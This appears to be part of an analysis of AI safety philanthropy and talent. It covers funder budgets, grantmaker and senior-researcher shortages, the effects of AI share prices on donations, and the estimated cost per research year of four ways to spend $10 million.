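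There is little evidence from employers about whether AI is changing whom they hire. The employers MATS interviewed predicted a greater need for people who can start new lines of research, but they were not describing a change that had already happened. There don't seem to be any figures showing safety groups cutting junior posts or adding senior ones because of AI. METR has money and some access to Anthropic's internal tools, yet it is still short of researchers. It would have less reason to keep searching for them if AI could already replace them.

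Fewer junior posts could make senior researchers scarcer later. In the earlier illustration, the number of senior researchers grew by 30 per cent a year when each trained two juniors. If agents do half of the juniors' work and each senior researcher trains only one, growth falls to 10 per cent. It recovers to 20 per cent if juniors who use agents become senior in two years instead of three. An employer who considers only this year's research would choose an agent whenever it was cheaper than a junior, so a donor who expects to need people with good judgement in 2030 may have to pay for some junior posts mainly as training.

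### Budgets and model access outside the labs

Safety groups outside the labs have far less computing power than the labs. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders. That figure is only an impression, and companies use much of their computing power for capability research. But grants for outsiders are certainly small by comparison. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). At the prices in the table, $50,000 would pay for the chips in five projects. The $12,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing would cover one.

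A donor can easily increase such budgets. Spending an extra $100,000 a year on AI agents for a researcher who costs $400,000 is worthwhile if it raises that person's output by more than a quarter. Many experienced researchers could probably get that increase on work that is easy to check. A newcomer who can't yet tell a good result from a bad one might gain less, or produce a lot of work that somebody else has to review.

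Research groups outside the labs can't buy access to models that the labs haven't released. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a group whose models are 3.6 months behind can give its agents tasks only half as long. This may matter little for repeating known experiments but a lot for studying how the newest models behave, which outsiders can't do at all without access to those models.

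## What an extra dollar of funding achieves

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people who work on it, which is the best reason to think another dollar achieves little. The figures below come from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's philanthropic funders. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

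| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $60 million | 8 |
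| **Total** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** | **109** |

These sums pay for policy work, security and training as well as technical research. Coefficient Giving itself reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, using a slightly different definition. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Total funding has more than tripled in a year, while McAleese's growth rates suggest that the number of safety staff rises by only 20 to 30 per cent a year. Funders choose the best projects first, so with three times the budget they have to fund weaker ones too. Experienced researchers take years to train, so much of the extra money may raise salaries or move people between safety groups.

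Some extra funding may go unspent for a time because there are too few grantmakers to give it away. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that when the foundation hires one grantmaker too few, the millions that person would have given away usually sit in an account for another year. Small donors who choose a good project can still run into this problem, because if Coefficient Giving would have funded the project anyway, the donation only leaves the foundation with more money that it lacks the staff time to spend.

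Good projects may be scarce too. When he was making technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Peter Favaloro said the foundation had looked for opportunities it was missing, and the team was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

### The money still to come

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that these donors might give about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure covers all causes. It is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and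 on the assumption that donors spend 10 per cent of those assets each year.

Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection and that nobody has committed to it. The philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global doubts, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, that the new donors will spend faster than earlier ones did. Spending 5 per cent of the assets a year, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, would provide $18.5 billion annually. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so even the higher figure would add less than 7 per cent.

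Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. If the share were 5 per cent, the field would receive an extra $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion a year. The lower sum would increase the 2026 total by half, and the higher one would double it.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company had already pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* put the company's pledge at $48 billion in October, and at the listing valuation it is worth $75 billion. The pledge is for public benefit in general, and the money becomes available only as someone sells the shares.

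The expected increase in funding is a reason for donors to give soon. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. If funds are about to become plentiful, a dollar given before then also competes with less money from other donors.

### Why good groups still ask for money

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that METR, MATS, Apollo Research, Palisade and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. Alexander has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks people to investigate for a month or two and then gives away millions of dollars. He couldn't see how Coefficient Giving could be desperate for grantmakers while such well-known groups still lacked money.

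Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more funding, and the effect of an outside donation depends on the reason. Some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient Giving and find it harder to raise money elsewhere, so a dollar from another donor is worth more to them than a dollar from the foundation. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard, so a donation would do some good but less than a typical grant. Others have found new uses for money since their last grant, or are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do, and a donation lets them start sooner.

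A list of groups short of money can go out of date quickly. Three months after Alexander named METR as short of money, it announced its $71 million in commitments and was short of people instead. But METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, so the new wealth at Anthropic won't help it much. A donor whose money comes from elsewhere may be unusually valuable to METR in a few years.

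The value of an extra dollar also depends on what an employer lacks. A small group may have a good applicant and a supervisor with time to spare, but no money for a salary. An extra dollar achieves a lot there, but much less at a group that offers salaries of $500,000 and still attracts nobody suitable. The field can therefore lack both research leaders and the money to employ newcomers.

Past successes are a poor guide to what an extra dollar would achieve now. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes how Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first programme had five fellows. That grant was extraordinarily good value, but it can't be repeated, and MATS now needs $40,800 for each fellow it adds.

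Suppose the field's first $100 million pays for 250 years of research, at $400,000 each, and the next $10 million pays for 15, at $667,000 each. The new money buys 40 per cent less research per dollar than the old, but the average cost rises only to $415,000, so a donor who relied on the average would be too optimistic. A donor who assumed that new money would achieve nothing because the field is already well funded would be much more mistaken, since the extra $10 million still pays for 15 years of research.

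### Too few people to give the money away

Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they give away $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

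Besides reading applications, grantmakers look for important work that nobody is doing, plan an organisation to do it and persuade someone to lead it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Other tasks, such as advising organisations and hiring colleagues, took about a third of Hazell's time. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough wait too long or fail because nobody could assess them properly.

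A new grantmaker adds less than the full $30 million, because much of that money would be given away later anyway. If research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumed in one version of its model, giving away $30 million a year sooner is worth $6 million, still many times a grantmaker's salary. If research keeps its value, giving the money sooner adds almost nothing. But if the backlog grows every year and some of the money never goes out in time to matter, the grantmaker could add much more than $6 million.

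Marcus Abramovitch, who commented on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 of them made grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. If a typical organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would have only three organisations to look after. He added that many safety staff work for labs or governments and need no grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the relevant group is people who could work on safety if funded, and that finding them takes time. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if there is plenty of money and too little to spend it on, some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

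His ratio weakens the case for adding people to review renewals, but it is less relevant to the search for founders, where the number of existing staff is a poor guide to how much work there is.

Funders can also give away more money per grantmaker by checking each grant less. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

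Larger grants save time too. The funder digest lists 226 public grants for Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025, an average of $1.8 million. Giving away $1 billion would take about 565 grants of that size, but only 200 grants of $5 million. However, larger grants move the shortage to the recipients, which have to hire many people at once. Mistakes about large grants also waste more money.

Coefficient Giving has trouble hiring grantmakers even though it can pay them. It extended a deadline in May because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer than planned. Some roles suit new graduates, but Muehlhauser says the foundation can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Research groups face the same limit with junior researchers.

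New funders will compete for staff. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* describes how donors with AI wealth recruit from nonprofits, especially in global development, and offer far more than those nonprofits could pay. If AI safety funders do the same, some of their new grantmakers will come from the groups their grants are meant to expand.

### Operations staff

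Groups that receive the money also need people to manage budgets, contracts and recruitment. People who run training programmes report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts may draw hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who meet the main requirements. Only about seven fellowships train people for non-research posts, and they will produce some 300 people in 2026, far fewer than the research fellowships. The people who gave these figures were launching a programme for such roles, so they had a reason to stress the need.

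Groups can hire accountants and lawyers from other industries. Senior managers who know the field well enough to plan a research programme or judge which staff it needs are harder to find, because candidates often have either management experience or knowledge of AI safety, but not both.

A research group without an operations manager can lose research time. Suppose a research leader who costs $500,000 a year spends two days a week on contracts, budgets and hiring. A manager who takes over this work for $200,000 a year lets the leader spend five days a week on research instead of three. Those two extra days cost the group $200,000 a year in the leader's pay, so it breaks even before counting any juniors the leader can now supervise. Donors who pay only for researchers may therefore get less research than if they also paid for operations staff.

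### How much depends on the price of AI shares

Funders disagree about how long the money will last. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, wrote a list of open questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. The list, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), begins with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher if anything.

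Chen suspects that AI safety funding is heavily exposed to such a crash. Lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation own shares in the labs. Older funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, may also have much of their wealth in AI. An 80 per cent fall would reduce Anthropic's $75 billion pledge to $15 billion.

A 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of a fund reduces its expected value by only 8 per cent. But an organisation can't plan for that average, because it will either receive the money it expected or lose most of it, as many groups found when FTX collapsed. A group that relies on one donor's shares to hire 50 people needs a reserve, or a donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI.

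Funding could be worth more after a crash in AI shares, although one of Chen's commenters thought a crash might not matter much because funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. In the earlier example, a lab researcher who was indifferent to safety wanted $1.15 million a year to join a nonprofit, including $600,000 to replace unvested shares. If those shares lost 80 per cent of their value, the same person would accept $670,000. A nonprofit with cash in the bank could then hire people it can't afford today, which is an argument for donors to sell some AI shares now, even if they don't spend all the proceeds at once.

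### What employers say a hire is worth

In the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of organisations in and around effective altruism to estimate the monetary value of their staff. The 2018 survey asked how much money would exactly compensate them if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. The average answers were around $1 million for a junior hire and several million for a senior one. People in the movement often cited such answers as evidence that it needed workers much more than donations.

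Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly didn't offer higher salaries or hire more of the people who applied. One explanation is that leaders based these valuations on people who had already proved themselves. The next applicant might turn out much worse, and leaders can't tell in advance. Losing an employee also interrupts projects and uses up managers' time in a way that not hiring someone new doesn't.

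A leader may also give a high answer because they have little use for more money. Suppose a group already has all the donations it can spend this year. Its leader might ask for $5 million to give up a researcher whose work is worth $500,000, because most of the money would sit in the bank. The leader of another group with identical staff but no money in the bank might ask for $500,000. At most a few dozen leaders answered such surveys, so one or two very large figures could pull up the average.

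There doesn't seem to be a newer survey of this kind for AI safety employers. The nearest thing is Muehlhauser's statement that a grantmaker will direct $30 million in a year, but that is the money the grantmaker allocates, and Coefficient Giving wouldn't give up $30 million to keep that person. A more useful survey would ask employers how much they would pay to fill an open post with the best applicant they had rejected, and how much to fill it with an applicant they would gladly hire. If the second figure were far higher than the first, employers would need better candidates more than they needed money for posts.

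### Four ways to spend $10 million

A donor with $10 million could pay for higher salaries, fellowships, computing power or a new organisation. Counting *research years*, each equal to one year of one researcher's work, helps to compare these options because it puts yearly salaries and one-time training costs on the same terms. The unit costs come from the earlier examples, so the results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

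- **Higher salaries.** The nonprofit with 35 researchers raises everyone's pay from $400,000 to $500,000. At an elasticity of 1, each new researcher costs $0.9 million a year.
- **Fellowships and first jobs.** Training costs $134,000 once for each additional researcher. The donor then pays a salary of $250,000 a year for three years, plus $50,000 a year towards a research manager who makes room for the newcomer.
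- **Computing power.** Existing researchers each receive $100,000 a year for AI agents and experiments, and get 25 per cent more done.
- **A new organisation.** The founder spends $1 million on setting it up, which is a guess, and then $400,000 a year on each researcher for three years.

| Use of $10 million | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Research years paid for | Research years added to the field | Cost per added year |
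|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salaries | None | $900,000 per new researcher | 11 | 6 | $1.8 million |
| Fellowships and first jobs | $134,000 per additional researcher | $300,000 per researcher | 29 | 29 | $345,000 |
| Computing power | None | $100,000 per existing researcher | 25 | 25 | $400,000 |
| New organisation | $1 million | $400,000 per researcher | 22 | 11 | $890,000 |

The last two columns assume that half the people hired through higher salaries or by the new organisation come from other safety groups, which can't replace them. If a hire costs *c* and a share *m* of hires come from such groups, each additional researcher costs

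*c*/(1 − *m*).

The cost doubles when *m* is a half and quadruples when it is three quarters. The fellowship figure of $134,000 needs no such correction, because it already excludes trainees who would have entered the field anyway. Spending on computing power does not move any researchers.

Doubling the cost overstates it if the other groups can replace the people they lose. In the earlier chain of vacancies, someone new eventually entered the field in 60 per cent of cases. At that rate, two hires, one of them from another safety group, would add 1.6 researchers instead of one. A year of research would then cost about $1.1 million through higher salaries and $560,000 through the new organisation. The order of the four options stays the same.

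The order of the two cheapest options, fellowships and computing power, is less certain. If computing power raised output by 30 per cent instead of 25, it would be slightly cheaper than fellowships. If it raised output by only 10 per cent, each research year would cost $1 million, more than at the new organisation. Fellowships look cheap partly because the table treats a newcomer's year as equal to an experienced researcher's. If a newcomer gets half as much done, the same amount of research costs $690,000.

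The ranking could change completely depending on whether anyone has time to supervise the newcomers. The fellowship option assumes that a research manager can free up enough of a senior researcher's time for this. If every senior researcher is fully occupied, the trained newcomers have nowhere to work and the money spent training them is wasted.

Higher salaries then look much better, provided they attract research leaders. Suppose a nonprofit adds one leader to the field for $1.8 million a year, and that person supervises five trained newcomers who had no job, at $250,000 each. The donor gets six research years for $3.05 million, or about $510,000 each, which is cheaper than the new organisation in the table. But the supply of leaders is the hardest to increase. If adding one costs $5 million a year, the cost per research year rises to about $1 million.

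A new organisation could also create places for newcomers if its founder hadn't supervised anyone before. This is one reason Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is looking for founders, and the foundation thinks many people now at frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects. Tsimerman's institute, which is starting with $10 million, will test whether a famous founder can bring in people from outside the field. If most of its staff are mathematicians new to safety, the correction for people hired from other groups will hardly apply.

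Training about 75 additional researchers would cost $10 million, excluding their later salaries. Fellowships already turn out roughly ten people for every new post, so without new posts, 75 more trainees would mostly add to the number of people looking for jobs. Spending the same amount on the training, salaries and supervision of ten newcomers would probably add more research, though training 75 would be an excellent use of the money if employers had posts for them.

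None of these prices would hold for much larger sums. The field could probably find room for the ten newcomers that $10 million would train and employ. At the same price, $1 billion would pay for nearly a thousand, about as many people as now do technical safety research. There aren't enough senior researchers to supervise that many newcomers.
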